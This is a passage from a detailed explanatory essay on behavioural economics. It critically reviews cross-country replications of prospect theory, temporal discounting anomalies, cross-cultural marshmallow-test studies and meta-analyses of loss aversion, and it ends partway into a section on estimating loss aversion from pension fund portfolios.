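The team counted a problem as replicated if a significant majority preferred the same option as in 1979. It counted a contrast as replicated if the answers to the two problems differed significantly in the same direction as in 1979. Problem 8 had no significant majority in 1979, which left 16 problems to test.

| | All countries together | Average of separate countries | Lowest | Highest |
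|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 15 of 16 | 81% | Chile (11 of 16) | United Kingdom (15 of 16) |
| Contrasts | 12 of 13 | 89% | Bulgaria and Chile (10 of 13) | Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong (13 of 13) |

Results varied more between problems than between countries. One problem replicated in only about 15% of countries, while others replicated in all of them. In problem 4, a majority no longer chose either option. The contrast with problem 3 still held in all 19 countries, because people were much more willing to take the gamble when the alternative was not certain.

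Ten of the 13 contrasts replicated in all 19 countries. The other three all tested the reflection effect and replicated in 16, 12 and only 3 countries, with the lowest count for the contrast between problems 4 and 8. Ruggeri's team argues that this pair is a poor test because people who are evenly split over gains have no preference to reverse when the gains become losses. That seems right for this pair, but it doesn't explain why the contrast based on a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 and a sure 5 failed in seven countries.

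A country's count also depends on its sample size. Suppose 55% of people in every country prefer option A in a problem. With 226 participants, the median for the 19 countries, a survey would find a significant majority only about a third of the time. The problem would seem to replicate in some countries and fail in others even though preferences were the same in all of them.

The results may depend as much on how the team recruited participants as on where they live. About a quarter came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest came through social media, forums, emails and personal contacts. All 13 contrasts replicated among the unpaid participants, but the contrast between problems 4 and 8 reversed among the paid ones. None of the participants in Australia, mainland China or Hong Kong came from Prolific, compared with 86% of the Americans. This may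 partly explain why every contrast replicated in those three places, although at least one failed to replicate in each of four other countries without paid participants.

#### Weaker effects than in 1979

About 77% of the effects were smaller than the original ones. A third of participants had heard of loss aversion, but this made little difference to their answers. Careless answers online are a more likely reason for the smaller effects. If one in five people chooses at random between two options, a majority of 90% shrinks to 82%. Kahneman and Tversky probably also published problems that had worked particularly well in their small samples, and such results tend to be weaker when a study is repeated.

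The team also looked at how each person answered both problems of a contrast. Prospect theory could account for 91% of these pairs of answers, but random answers would fit it 75% of the time, because it allows three of the four possible combinations. A more informative result is that 47% of the pairs violated expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, and only 9% in the opposite direction.

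Even so, the most common number of such violations per person was five out of 13. Few people always choose as prospect theory predicts. In an interview for *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (O'Grady, 2020), Ruggeri says that people who do not fit the pattern are neither wrong nor strange, and that policymakers should expect to meet them.

### Why the replication does not measure loss aversion

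Researchers cannot estimate a loss aversion coefficient (λ) from the 17 problems. Each problem was designed to involve only gains or only losses, so λ cancels out. In problem 7, for example, someone with a λ of 1 makes the same choice as someone with a λ of 3 if their other parameters are equal.

The framing effect in problems 12 and 13 doesn't require loss aversion either. With the 1992 estimates, an even chance of winning 1,000 is worth 0.77 times as much as a sure gain of 500, so people take the sure gain. An even chance of losing 1,000 is 0.84 times as bad as a sure loss of 500, so people take the gamble. Neither ratio depends on λ. To measure λ, the team would have needed gambles in which people could win or lose, like the ones in INTRA and the 30-country experiment.

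The press account from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, describes loss aversion as the idea that "people prefer small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky outcomes". That is closer to risk aversion, or to the certainty effect in problem 3, where nobody can lose anything. The press account also reverses the reflection effect, giving it as risk seeking for gains and risk aversion for losses. The article's introduction makes the same mistake. The article is more careful about loss aversion, and Ruggeri's team acknowledges that a successful replication does not answer all the criticisms of it.

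### Five anomalies of choice over time

The second collaboration, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries, which have about 76% of the world's population. The median country sample was 209 people. The questions were available in 40 languages, and the amounts again depended on local incomes.

Americans first chose between 500 dollars now and 550 in 12 months. If they took the money now, the later amount rose to 600 and then, if they still refused to wait, to 750. If they chose to wait, it fell to 510 and then 505. The series ended as soon as a person switched. Participants then answered a similar series about paying money, and a third with gains ten times as large.

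The team used these answers and a few more choices to look for five anomalies, which are patterns that a person with a single constant discount rate would not show. The table gives an example of each and the percentage of all participants who showed it.

| Anomaly | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute magnitude | Takes 500 dollars now over 550 in a year, but waits a year for 5,500 instead of taking 5,000 now | 13.8% |
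| Gain–loss asymmetry | Would rather receive 500 now than 550 in a year, but would also rather pay 500 now than 550 in a year | 40.1% |
| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Won't wait a year for an extra 50 on top of 500, but won't give up 50 of a later 550 to get the money now | Between 13.8% and 40.1% |
| Present bias | Takes 500 now over 550 in one year, but prefers 550 in two years to 500 in one | Between 13.8% and 40.1% |
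| Subadditivity | Refuses an extra 100 for waiting either the first or the second year, but accepts an extra 200 for waiting both | 10.7% |

In the last example, someone who refuses a return of 20% a year should need more than 720 dollars (500 × 1.2 × 1.2) after two years to give up 500 dollars now, but this person accepts 700.

All five anomalies appeared in all 61 countries, and gain–loss asymmetry was the most common in 49 of them. Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly and 33% showed more than one, but only 2% showed four.

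Finding an anomaly in every country is a weak test, because a few careless respondents in each could produce it. Someone who tosses a coin for the two choices in the first example will show the reversal a quarter of the time. A better test is whether people reverse their choices more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one, as they did in the 2020 study.

The survey's offers also determine who can show an anomaly. Someone who wants 80% interest for the first year and 60% for the second is present biased, but takes the earlier money in every choice offered, so they never reverse and are counted as consistent. This probably explains why present bias was slightly more common in richer countries, where fewer people always choose the earlier money.

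### A score from 0 to 19

To compare countries, the team added up each participant's choices to get a discounting score. The score runs from 0, for someone who always waits for gains and pays at once, to 19, for someone who always takes gains at once and puts off payments.

The score is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it mixes patience about gains with attitudes to payments. People who dislike owing money therefore look more patient than they are. The score also cannot be converted into δ or an annual discount rate. Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports and the team's replies as *Peer Review Information* (2022). One referee, Matúš Adamkovič, doubted that the score was reliable or valid, and accepted it after the team added a justification to the supplement. When Adamkovič could not run the team's code, the team checked it and found that it had added one point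 to everybody's score, which did not affect comparisons between people or countries.

National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, with an overall mean of 10.3. Adamkovič pointed out that the gap between these two countries is about two standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Argentine discounts more than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 92% of the time. This makes the article's description of the differences as "only modest variability" hard to accept.

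The authors replied that people within a country differ even more than countries do. Countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, and for between 2% and 8% of the variation in each anomaly. Most variation is therefore within countries, although 20% is more than the 13.5% that Falk and colleagues found for patience in the GPS. The authors also pointed out that individual scores in Pakistan, which had the narrowest spread, ranged over 12 points, compared with 7 points between the highest and lowest national averages. This comparison is weaker evidence, because extreme individuals will nearly always be further apart than averages.

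### Income, inequality and inflation

Ruggeri and colleagues wanted to know whether poor people discount more because they are poor or because of where they live. They found that the gap between a person's income and the local median had no significant relationship with the discounting score. Scores were higher in countries with a lower GDP per person and in countries with more income inequality. (The article gives a coefficient of 0.09 for inequality with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.06, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

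In reply to a referee, the team graphed discounting by personal income and country-level inequality. In the more equal countries, income made little difference to discounting. In the more unequal ones, people with low to average incomes discounted more than richer people. Rich people in very unequal countries discounted more than poor people in very equal ones, although the team calls these effects small.

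Personal finances may still matter. People with more financial assets generally discounted less, except for the extremely wealthy. The team's analysis of income also held assets, debt, education and employment constant. If a higher income makes people more patient by allowing them to save, this analysis attributes that effect to their savings rather than their income.

The same referee thought it premature to claim that the study "disrupts any notion" that people with lower incomes make worrying decisions, and the published version says "some notions". The journal's editors also told the team not to present correlations as causes, but the article still calls a challenging environment "highly influential". Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, including how far people trust banks and governments, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the effects of these differences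 from those of inequality.

Inflation was particularly strongly related to discounting, though the relationship levelled off at the highest inflation rates. This is partly because inflation reduces what a later payment can buy. Prices in Argentina rose by about 51% during 2021, so even the best offer, 50% more after a year, would have bought slightly less than the original sum. Even a perfectly patient Argentine who expected this should have taken the money now every time. Unlike the GPS, the survey did not ask people to assume stable prices, because Ruggeri and colleagues set out to study the effect of inflation.

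However, people who adjust for inflation should also put off payments, because inflation makes a fixed debt cheaper to repay. The team found that people in countries with extreme inflation discounted gains very heavily but not payments, so their answers can't be a simple correction for rising prices. They may dislike debt, or fear that life will get even harder and leave them unable to pay later.

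Higher inflation also went with fewer anomalies of every kind except gain–loss asymmetry. The paper suggests that people in bad financial circumstances may choose the earlier gain every time, which leaves no reversals to count. The result therefore doesn't mean that inflation makes people more rational.

### Online volunteers and imaginary money

Neither study used representative samples. In the 2020 study, the median age was 29 and 67% of participants had been to university. The proportion with a university education ranged from 42% in Sweden to 86% in mainland China, though one would expect it to be higher in Sweden. No African country took part, after an attempt in Kenya met with little response or negative reactions.

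The 2022 study reached many more poor countries, including five in sub-Saharan Africa, but 29 of the 61 were in Europe. Local collaborators posted the survey in online discussions, for example below news articles or in groups of football supporters, and sent it to charities and other organisations. This reaches a more varied group than recruiting in lecture halls. But the people who can answer an online survey in English or a national language are a small, educated minority in some countries and close to the whole adult population in others, so the samples, like INTRA's students, may differ less in patience than the countries' populations do.

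The team discarded nearly half of the 25,877 responses it received. More than 9,000 people had not finished, almost 6,000 had answered too quickly, and 6,141 had failed an attention check, with many people in more than one of these groups. The check offered a choice between receiving money now and paying the same amount in a year. Anyone who understands the question should choose to receive money, but someone clicking at random would pass half the time. If everyone who failed was clicking at random, about as many random clickers would have passed. The speed limit should have caught some of them, but not those who answered slowly and carelessly.

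All the choices in both studies involved imaginary money. Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real, but real money did change people's answers in the studies by Meissner and colleagues and by Holt and Laury. When comparing countries, the bigger worry is that people in some places may be more willing than others to describe themselves as patient. A referee of the 2022 study made this objection and asked the authors to mention the imaginary money in the abstract. They replied that they had done so, but the published abstract doesn't mention it.

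### The same pattern but not the same strength

A contrast counts as replicated in a country if the difference is significant, whether it changes the choices of a tenth of the participants or half of them. Countries with identical replication rates can therefore still differ greatly. For all 17 problems in the 2020 study, the proportion choosing each option varied between countries by more than chance would explain. In the 2022 study, the same was true of the discounting score and of every anomaly. Subadditivity, for example, appeared in 2.7% of participants in Lebanon and 20.7% in New Zealand.

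Describing problems in words may add to the differences between countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, compared choices between gambles that people read about with choices between options they had learned about by trying them. They concluded that choices from descriptions are "more permeable to cultural factors". Ruggeri's two studies used only problems presented as descriptions.

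The certainty effect was the most consistent in strength across countries. The difference in answers between problems 3 and 4 did not vary significantly across the 19 countries, and neither did the equivalent difference for losses, between problems 7 and 8. This suggests that willingness to gamble differs between countries, but that removing certainty changes people's choices by a similar amount. Moderate differences could still have gone undetected, because there were only 19 countries, most of them European and rich.

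## Children waiting for a treat in different cultures

All the surveys described so far asked people about payments weeks, months or years away. Four-year-olds can't answer such questions, so psychologists put a treat in front of them and measure how long they leave it alone. The evidence across cultures comes from a handful of societies, usually with about 60 to 125 children from each. Nobody has run the test in dozens of countries with a common procedure.

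### The marshmallow test

In the 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began testing whether children from the Stanford University community would wait for a treat. In the version used in *Cultures Crossing* (Yanaoka, Michaelson, Guild and colleagues, 2022), the child first spends about eight minutes colouring with the experimenter. The experimenter then puts a marshmallow on the table and tells the child they can eat it right away, or wait while the experimenter gets more from another room and then have two. The experimenter leaves and watches from outside. The test ends if the child licks or eats the marshmallow, opens the door or gets upset. Otherwise the experimenter returns after 15 minutes with the second marshmallow.

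Researchers record how many minutes the child waited, or just whether the child lasted to the end. Luo and Pattanakul (2020) point out in *Infant expectations of instant or delayed gratification* that the children do not know how long the wait will be.

Researchers also set different time limits, such as seven, ten or 15 minutes, so a child who would give in after eight minutes passes a seven-minute test but fails a ten-minute one. The instructions vary too. In the Brazilian study *2D:4D Digit Ratio Predicts Delay of Gratification in Preschoolers*, the experimenter told 141 children in their classrooms to wait for the teacher's permission, and the teacher then said they could eat their candy at any time. Ranking countries by results from separate national studies would therefore be a mistake, because a fair comparison needs one team using the same rules in each place.

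### German and Cameroonian four-year-olds

*Waiting for the Second Treat* (Lamm, Keller and colleagues, 2018) compared 125 children from middle-class German families with 76 children of Nso farmers in rural Cameroon. The treat was a lollipop or a chocolate bar for the German children, whichever they preferred, and a puff-puff, a small local doughnut, for the Nso children. Lamm explained in The Counter's *Dare I eat a marshmallow?* that the test only works with familiar treats. Because the treats differed, the two groups may not have been equally tempted.

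Science News' *African farmers’ kids conquer the marshmallow test* gives the counts. 53 of the 76 Nso children (70%) waited the full ten minutes, but only 35 of the 125 German children (28%) did. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. (The article calls this the first marshmallow test of non-Western children. That is doubtful, because three researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Yu, Kam and Lee (2016), in *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification*, had already reported a similar task with 138 kindergarten children.)

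The two groups also behaved differently while they waited. German children sang, talked to themselves, turned away or left the room to look for the researcher. Lamm says in WGBH's *Want to teach your kids self-control* (2017) that they were "really fighting the waiting period". Most Nso children sat still and showed little emotion, and eight fell asleep.

Lamm and colleagues attribute the difference to parenting. They had filmed many of the same children, 63 in Germany and 57 in Cameroon, playing with their mothers at nine months. Nso mothers directed the play and said they valued obedience and solidarity, while German mothers more often let the baby take the lead and valued independence. Children whose mothers were more directive tended to wait longer at age four.

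However, this correlation comes partly from combining two groups, so anything else that differs between Nso and German families would also predict waiting. Among the German children alone, those with the most lenient mothers also waited least, which is better evidence that parenting matters. But Jarrett (2017), in *Rural Cameroonian pre-schoolers just aced Mischel’s iconic Marshmallow Test*, notes that mothers also pass on their genes, so this result does not establish that parenting is the cause.

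### A smaller gap in Kenya

If strict parenting explained the longer waits, children from other farming communities with similar values should also wait much longer than German children. In *Children Delay Gratification for Cooperative Ends*, Koomen, Grueneisen and Herrmann (2020) tested 104 German and 103 Kenyan children aged five and six. The Kenyan children were Kikuyu, a group in which parents also emphasise obedience and emotional control.

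The children came in pairs, and each sat alone in a room with a cookie for ten minutes. In some pairs, each child's second cookie depended only on their own waiting, as in the usual test. In other pairs, both children had to wait or neither would get a second cookie. Children in a third group believed that their partner's second cookie depended on them, but that their own did not depend on their partner. The table combines the results from the two countries.

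| Condition | Ate in the first minute | Ate later | Waited ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child for themselves | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Both had to wait | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| Partner depended on the child | 28% | 30% | 42% |

In the first two conditions, Kikuyu children were somewhat more likely to wait than German children, but the difference was no longer significant when Koomen and colleagues included the third. One way to compare the two studies is by the odds of waiting, the number of children who waited for each one who gave in. The odds were 2.3 for the Nso (53/23) and 0.39 for the Germans (35/90), a ratio of about 6. In Koomen and colleagues' analysis of all three conditions, the odds for the Kikuyu were only about 1.6 times those for the Germans (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.4).

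So the Nso result does not seem to hold for African farming communities in general, and an emphasis on obedience is probably not enough to produce it. The comparison is rough, though, because the Kenyan children were older and were offered a different treat. They also took the test at local schools, while the German children came to a laboratory. If anything, I would expect a school to make children more obedient.

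A child who waited alone was sure to get a second cookie. When two partners both had to wait, about half of the children gave in, so a child who waited had only about an even chance of being rewarded. Yet nearly twice as many children waited with a partner as alone, although children who cared only about cookies should have waited less often. Koomen and colleagues suggest that the children felt committed to their partner and didn't want to let them down.

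### Marshmallows and presents in Japan and the United States

Yanaoka and colleagues suspected that children wait more easily for things they are used to waiting for. Japanese children usually wait until everyone has food and then say "itadakimasu" together before eating. American children get less practice at this, but they often have to wait until Christmas or the end of a birthday party to open presents. Japanese children receive presents throughout the year and typically open them at once.

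The team tested 80 four- and five-year-olds in Japan and 58 in the United States. It randomly assigned each child to a marshmallow or a toy in a small wrapped box. The longest possible wait was 15 minutes.

| Country | Median wait for a marshmallow | Median wait for a present |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

Japanese children were much more patient than American children when waiting for marshmallows but much less patient when waiting for presents, so testing only one reward would have given a misleading picture. General explanations such as stricter parenting or greater trust in adults cannot explain this reversal, because they should affect waiting for both kinds of reward.

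The medians probably exaggerate the effect. Children who give in tend to do so early, so a median can jump from a few minutes to nearly 15 if a few more children hold out. The difference between marshmallows and presents was only just significant among the Americans (p = 0.049), but the evidence for the reversal between the countries was much stronger (p = 0.002).

Parents' answers support the habit explanation for food. Japanese parents reported stronger habits of waiting at meals than American parents did, and Japanese children with stronger habits waited longer for the marshmallow (a correlation of 0.57) but not significantly longer for the present (0.20). The explanation is largely untested for presents because the team did not ask about habits of waiting to open them. American children also said they liked opening presents more than eating marshmallows, while Japanese children liked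 both about equally, so a second present may have been worth more to the Americans.

A more recent comparison, *Bilingual and Bicultural*, found that children living in the United States waited longer than children in Korea, after controlling for age and verbal ability. This fits the habit explanation less well, because Koreans traditionally wait for the eldest person at the table to start eating, which should make Korean children good at waiting for food. The paper's speculative explanation is that choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later did not remind children of mealtimes. This is not very convincing, because Yanaoka and colleagues also offered a choice, with no elder at the table, and at least half of the Japanese children in their study waited the full 15 minutes for a marshmallow.

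### Trust, obedience and hunger

Waiting for a second treat makes sense only if the adult will bring it. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* tested this with three- and four-year-olds, who normally waited an average of about 12 minutes out of a possible 15. After an adult had failed to keep commitments, the average fell to about 9 minutes in one group and 7 in another. KQED's *Want to teach your kids self-control* reports that the Nso children in Lamm and colleagues' study waited about twice as long as the German children, a proportional difference only slightly larger than the fall from 12 to 7 minutes. A difference between countries could therefore reflect how much children trust an unfamiliar adult.

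Obedience is harder to rule out as an explanation. The experimenter says that either choice is fine, but a child who has learned to do what adults want may think the experimenter wants them to wait. The psychologist Ozlem Ayduk told Science News that it was unclear whether the Nso children had more self-control or were just obeying. The anthropologist Barry Hewlett expects that most hunter-gatherer children, who show little deference to adults, would eat the treat right away, but as of 2017 no one had tested them.

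How long a child waits also depends on appetite. *Delay of Gratification Predicts Eating in the Absence of Hunger* treats waiting for food as a measure of how well children regulate their appetite, and uses separate tasks for attention and inhibition. A child who has just had lunch can leave a cookie alone more easily than a hungry child, but also has less reason to want a second one. Cultural comparisons could therefore overstate or understate the difference in patience if one group usually takes the test closer to a meal or seldom gets sweets.

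### Does waiting predict later success?

The test became famous because Mischel and his colleagues found that children who waited longer did better at school and had fewer behavioural problems as teenagers. Watts, Duncan and Quan checked this finding with a much larger and more varied American sample in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018). According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the famous 'Marshmallow test' may be wrong* (2018), they had data on 918 children and concentrated on those whose mothers had not completed college.

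In that group, each additional minute that children waited at age four was associated with achievement about 0.1 standard deviations higher at age 15. This association was half the size of the original one, and it shrank by two thirds when Watts and colleagues controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and those who could not. Links with behaviour at 15 were much weaker and rarely statistically significant.

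How long children wait is related to their family background. HCPLive's *Replication of marshmallow test reveals delayed gratification may be less predictive* reports that 68% of children whose mothers had a degree reached the seven-minute limit, compared with 45% of the others. But poverty doesn't always make children give in sooner. Most of the Nso children lived in mud-brick houses without water or electricity, yet they waited longer than middle-class German children.

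A team including Armin Falk, who also led the GPS, thinks Watts and colleagues played down the test too much. In Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, the team points out that children who waited still did significantly better on a test ten years later. The two teams mainly disagree about what the correlation means. Controlling for early cognitive ability removes part of the real effect of waiting if waiting helps children learn, but leaving out that control exaggerates the effect if clever children simply find waiting easier. The seven-minute limit adds to the uncertainty, because more than half of the children reached it and so count as equally patient.

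Later follow-ups have found little connection between how long children waited and how they fared later in life. Among 702 people from the data set that Watts and colleagues used, those who had waited longer at age four had slightly more education at 26 (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared after adjustment for family background. Waiting time did not predict their earnings, debts or contact with the police.

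Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, followed up 113 of the original Stanford children in their late 40s. How long they had waited as children had an average correlation of only 0.02 with 11 outcomes such as wealth and income. For an index that added answers to questions about self-control at ages 17, 27 and 37, the average correlation was 0.19. However, 79 of the 113 had taken a version of the test that the researchers considered uninformative about self-control, so the study provides little evidence about the standard version.

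### Why minutes of waiting are not a discount rate

Researchers often mention the marshmallow test alongside adults' choices about money. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, for example, likens it to choosing between 20 pounds now and 100 pounds in six months. Both are choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, but converting one into the other gives absurd results.

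If a child values one treat now as much as two in ten minutes, exponential discounting implies that a treat loses half its value with every ten minutes of delay. At that rate, the child would want 2^144 treats, a number with 44 digits, to wait a full day. The GPS staircase covers interest rates only up to 93% a year, and any adult within that range should easily wait ten minutes for a second treat.

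Strong present bias could explain why the child gives in. If β, the weight given to later rewards, is below 0.5, two treats later are worth less than one now. But the child may also doubt that the adult will return, or not care much about a second treat, and a single waiting time doesn't show which reason applies. The child also has to keep resisting real food without knowing when the wait will end, whereas adults in a survey make one choice about a known delay, usually with imaginary money.

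Children also seem to learn to wait for a treat earlier than they learn to choose between delayed rewards, though the evidence comes from only three studies. *Neuropsychological Development of Cool and Hot Executive Functions* reviews research on children aged 6 to 12. Two of the studies it covers used tasks like the marshmallow test and found no clear improvement with age, because most children could already do them by about seven. The only study that used a discounting task found that performance continued to improve.

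The Nso result does not contradict the GPS finding that adults in Western Europe were more patient on average than those in sub-Saharan Africa, because the two tasks were different. The adults chose between money today and money in a year, and that choice depends on how urgently they need the money and whether they expect to be paid. The Nso children only had to believe that someone would soon come back with another puff-puff.

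## Loss aversion pooled across studies and inferred from pension funds

Loss aversion also varies with the task, but for many years researchers took its size from a single experiment. The often-quoted λ of 2.25 is the median from Tversky and Kahneman's 25 graduate students in 1992. They did not publish a mean or any measure of how much the students differed. Brown and colleagues note that economists, including some who would prefer a value based on many studies, still use 2.25 in models of financial markets.

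### Pooling 607 estimates

Brown and colleagues therefore collected the estimates published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. Their search of Web of Science, a database of academic journals, returned 1,547 papers. They discarded 833 as irrelevant, read the other 714 and asked economists on a mailing list for more. This gave them 607 estimates from 150 articles. They left out studies that only compared people's selling and buying prices for an object, because converting that gap into a λ requires assumptions the original researchers had not made.

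Some articles fit one λ to everybody's choices, while others estimate a λ for each participant and report the mean or the median. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

To combine the estimates, Brown and colleagues moved each one towards the overall mean, and moved imprecise ones further:

adjusted λ = (1 − ω) × reported λ + ω × overall mean, where ω = SE² / (SE² + τ²)

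SE is the estimate's standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. In the simplest model, τ is 0.75 and the overall mean is 1.81. This model adjusts a reported λ of 4 to 2.6 if its standard error is 1, but only to 3.9 if its standard error is 0.2.

Brown and colleagues' preferred model also groups the estimates by article, so that INTRA's 53 country values do not count as 53 independent studies. It gives a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That range excludes both 1 and 2.25. The team had offered a prize at a 2019 conference for the best guess at the result, and the 37 guesses averaged only 1.64.

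The narrow interval applies to the average λ across studies, and individual results vary much more widely. In the preferred model, the standard deviation between articles is 0.74, which implies that 95% of articles would have an average λ between about 0.9 and 3.8. Sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variation among estimates, so larger samples alone would not make the estimates agree.

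Differences in study design explain little of this variation. λ was about 0.55 higher in field experiments than in laboratories (95% interval −0.01 to 1.07) and 0.17 higher in the general population than among students (−0.14 to 0.48). Whether the money was real made almost no difference. In the 2021 version of the analysis, all recorded characteristics together explained 14% of the variance between estimates.

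### Few studies from Africa and South America

The estimates come from 71 countries and regions, but almost three quarters of the studies took place in Europe or North America. The table gives the number of studies, out of 185, and the difference in λ from Europe after adjustment for study design. (An article counts as several studies if it covers several continents or kinds of participants.)

| Continent | Studies | Difference in λ from Europe | 95% interval |
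|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 78 | – | – |
| North America | 56 | −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.13 |
| Asia | 25 | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 |
| Africa | 8 | −0.19 | −0.44 to 0.09 |
| Oceania | 7 | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.21 |
| South America | 6 | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.18 |

Only Oceania clearly differs from Europe. The comparisons for Africa and South America probably depend heavily on INTRA and the 30-country experiment, which both used the same questions in every country. Because the meta-analysis includes these two studies, it is not an independent check on them. About half of all the studies used university populations, so there is very little evidence on ordinary adults in poor countries.

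### Publication bias

If journals tend to reject studies that find no loss aversion, the published average will be too high. One sign of this would be many imprecise estimates far above the mean and few equally imprecise ones far below it. Brown and colleagues found this pattern, but it could also arise without bias, because λ has no upper limit and normally cannot fall below zero, and because high estimates tend to have larger standard errors.

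A more worrying possibility is that the true λ is about 0.8 to 1 and journals prefer larger, noisier results, which would explain why many of the most precise estimates are low. Brown and colleagues reject this explanation because the pattern appears only where articles report a standard error, and journals are unlikely to favour large results only in those articles. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the team had to predict the missing standard errors of 124 of the other estimates from λ itself, so these cannot provide an independent test. That leaves 68 estimates, for which the team calculated the standard errors from other published figures.

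A comparison with unpublished papers is more reassuring. Their λ was about 0.25 lower than in published economics papers, but the difference was not statistically significant (−0.67 to 0.15). Even if the difference is real, unpublished papers still show considerable loss aversion. But only 20 of the 150 articles were unpublished, and if a common method inflates λ in both groups, this comparison would not reveal it.

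### Is loss aversion general?

Two earlier meta-analyses found lower values. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) pooled 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands and obtained a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between the studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, used only mixed-gamble experiments whose original data they could get. According to Brown and colleagues, Walasek and his co-authors fitted one model to all 19 data sets and obtained an average λ of 1.31. Using one model makes the estimates easier to compare, but the sample is small and leaves out most of the literature.

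Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. David Gal, quoted in Collins's *The case against loss aversion*, denies that people generally avoid losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. Kahneman, by contrast, called the concept "our most useful contribution to the study of decision making", according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann replied to the sceptics in 2020 with large samples, in which the average λ was above 1 even for losses of 2 to 7 euros.

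Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that the lists in that reply produce loss aversion by themselves. In one list, people could accept or reject an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 10, 25, 50 or 100. The score is the win divided by the smallest loss a person rejects, so someone who rejects everything gets a 10, and the other possible scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0. A person who picks a stopping point at random would average 3.4 without giving losses any extra weight. (Zeif and Yechiam put this at 3.47.)

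The first study repeated the original questions online. Only 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6 dollars, and the average λ was 1.46. A second study offered losses of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 dollars against the same 6-dollar win, in random order. In that study, 51% accepted the bet with the 6-dollar loss, and the average λ was 0.92. Nobody can score above 1.5 on the new list, so it hides strong loss aversion, but the 51% acceptance rate does not depend on how λ is scored.

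Loss aversion reappeared at higher stakes. With symmetric lists, the average λ was 1.16 for losses averaging 40 dollars and 1.54 for amounts around 100 dollars. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an online record of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair because both sides found loss aversion for losses of around 100 dollars and disagree mainly about smaller ones.

This dispute affects the international studies in different ways. INTRA asked students to name the win they would need to accept a possible loss, so an uneven list cannot explain its average of about 2. One of the two losses it used was 100 dollars. The 30-country experiment found a λ of 1.94 with losses of no more than 20 euros, but it used a price list, so the format may account for part of that figure.

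#### Half of Americans may be loss tolerant

Someone with a λ below 1 is loss tolerant, meaning they give a gain more weight than an equal loss. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found that about half of American adults are loss tolerant. They questioned 3,000 people in representative samples and paid participants for some of their choices. A computer chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, and some questions included gambles that lose money on average.

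All 1,000 Americans in one sample were offered an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, and 60% accepted. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh did. A group of 87 experts had predicted about 30% for both samples. Random answers could raise acceptance to at most 50%, so carelessness alone can't explain the result. A general liking for gambling doesn't explain it either, since only 39% of the 1,000 preferred an even chance of 15 dollars or nothing to 5.90 for sure, compared with 49% of the students.

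Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently, and they held more of their assets in stocks, which suggests that the answers reflect real preferences. They tended to have lower cognitive ability. Among people under 35 with a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, about the same as among students.

In the pooled data, by contrast, λ is slightly higher in the general population than among students. Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier surveys missed loss tolerance because of the questions they used. One well-known survey offered 56 lotteries, none with a negative average payoff, so it could not identify people who would accept such a lottery. However, Meissner and colleagues also used broad samples, in eight European countries, and estimated a λ of 1.93, so it is too early to extend the American result to other countries. If that result holds elsewhere, INTRA and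 the 30-country experiment overstate the loss aversion of whole populations, perhaps most in countries where few people go to university.

### What pension funds reveal

Xie and colleagues inferred λ from how pension funds divided their money between shares, bonds, other investments and cash from 2004 to 2015, rather than from questionnaires. Their sample consists of 26 OECD members plus Brazil, Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand, although they describe all 31 as OECD countries.

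Shares earn more than cash on average but sometimes do badly. If a fund holds few shares even though they pay well, its managers presumably dislike losses. Xie and colleagues assume that each fund has chosen the best possible mix for its preferences, which requires the following for every risky investment:

extra return = φ × v × s^(v−1) × (λ × L − G)

Here the extra return is the investment's average return minus the return on cash, s is the proportion of the fund in the investment, and φ is general risk aversion. L and G measure the average loss and gain, after probability weighting, with each outcome raised to the power v. The reference point is the expected return, so a year in which shares earn 3% when 7% was expected counts as a loss. The team fixed v at 1.1, so three risky investments give three equations for the three remaining unknowns: λ, φ and the degree of probability weighting.

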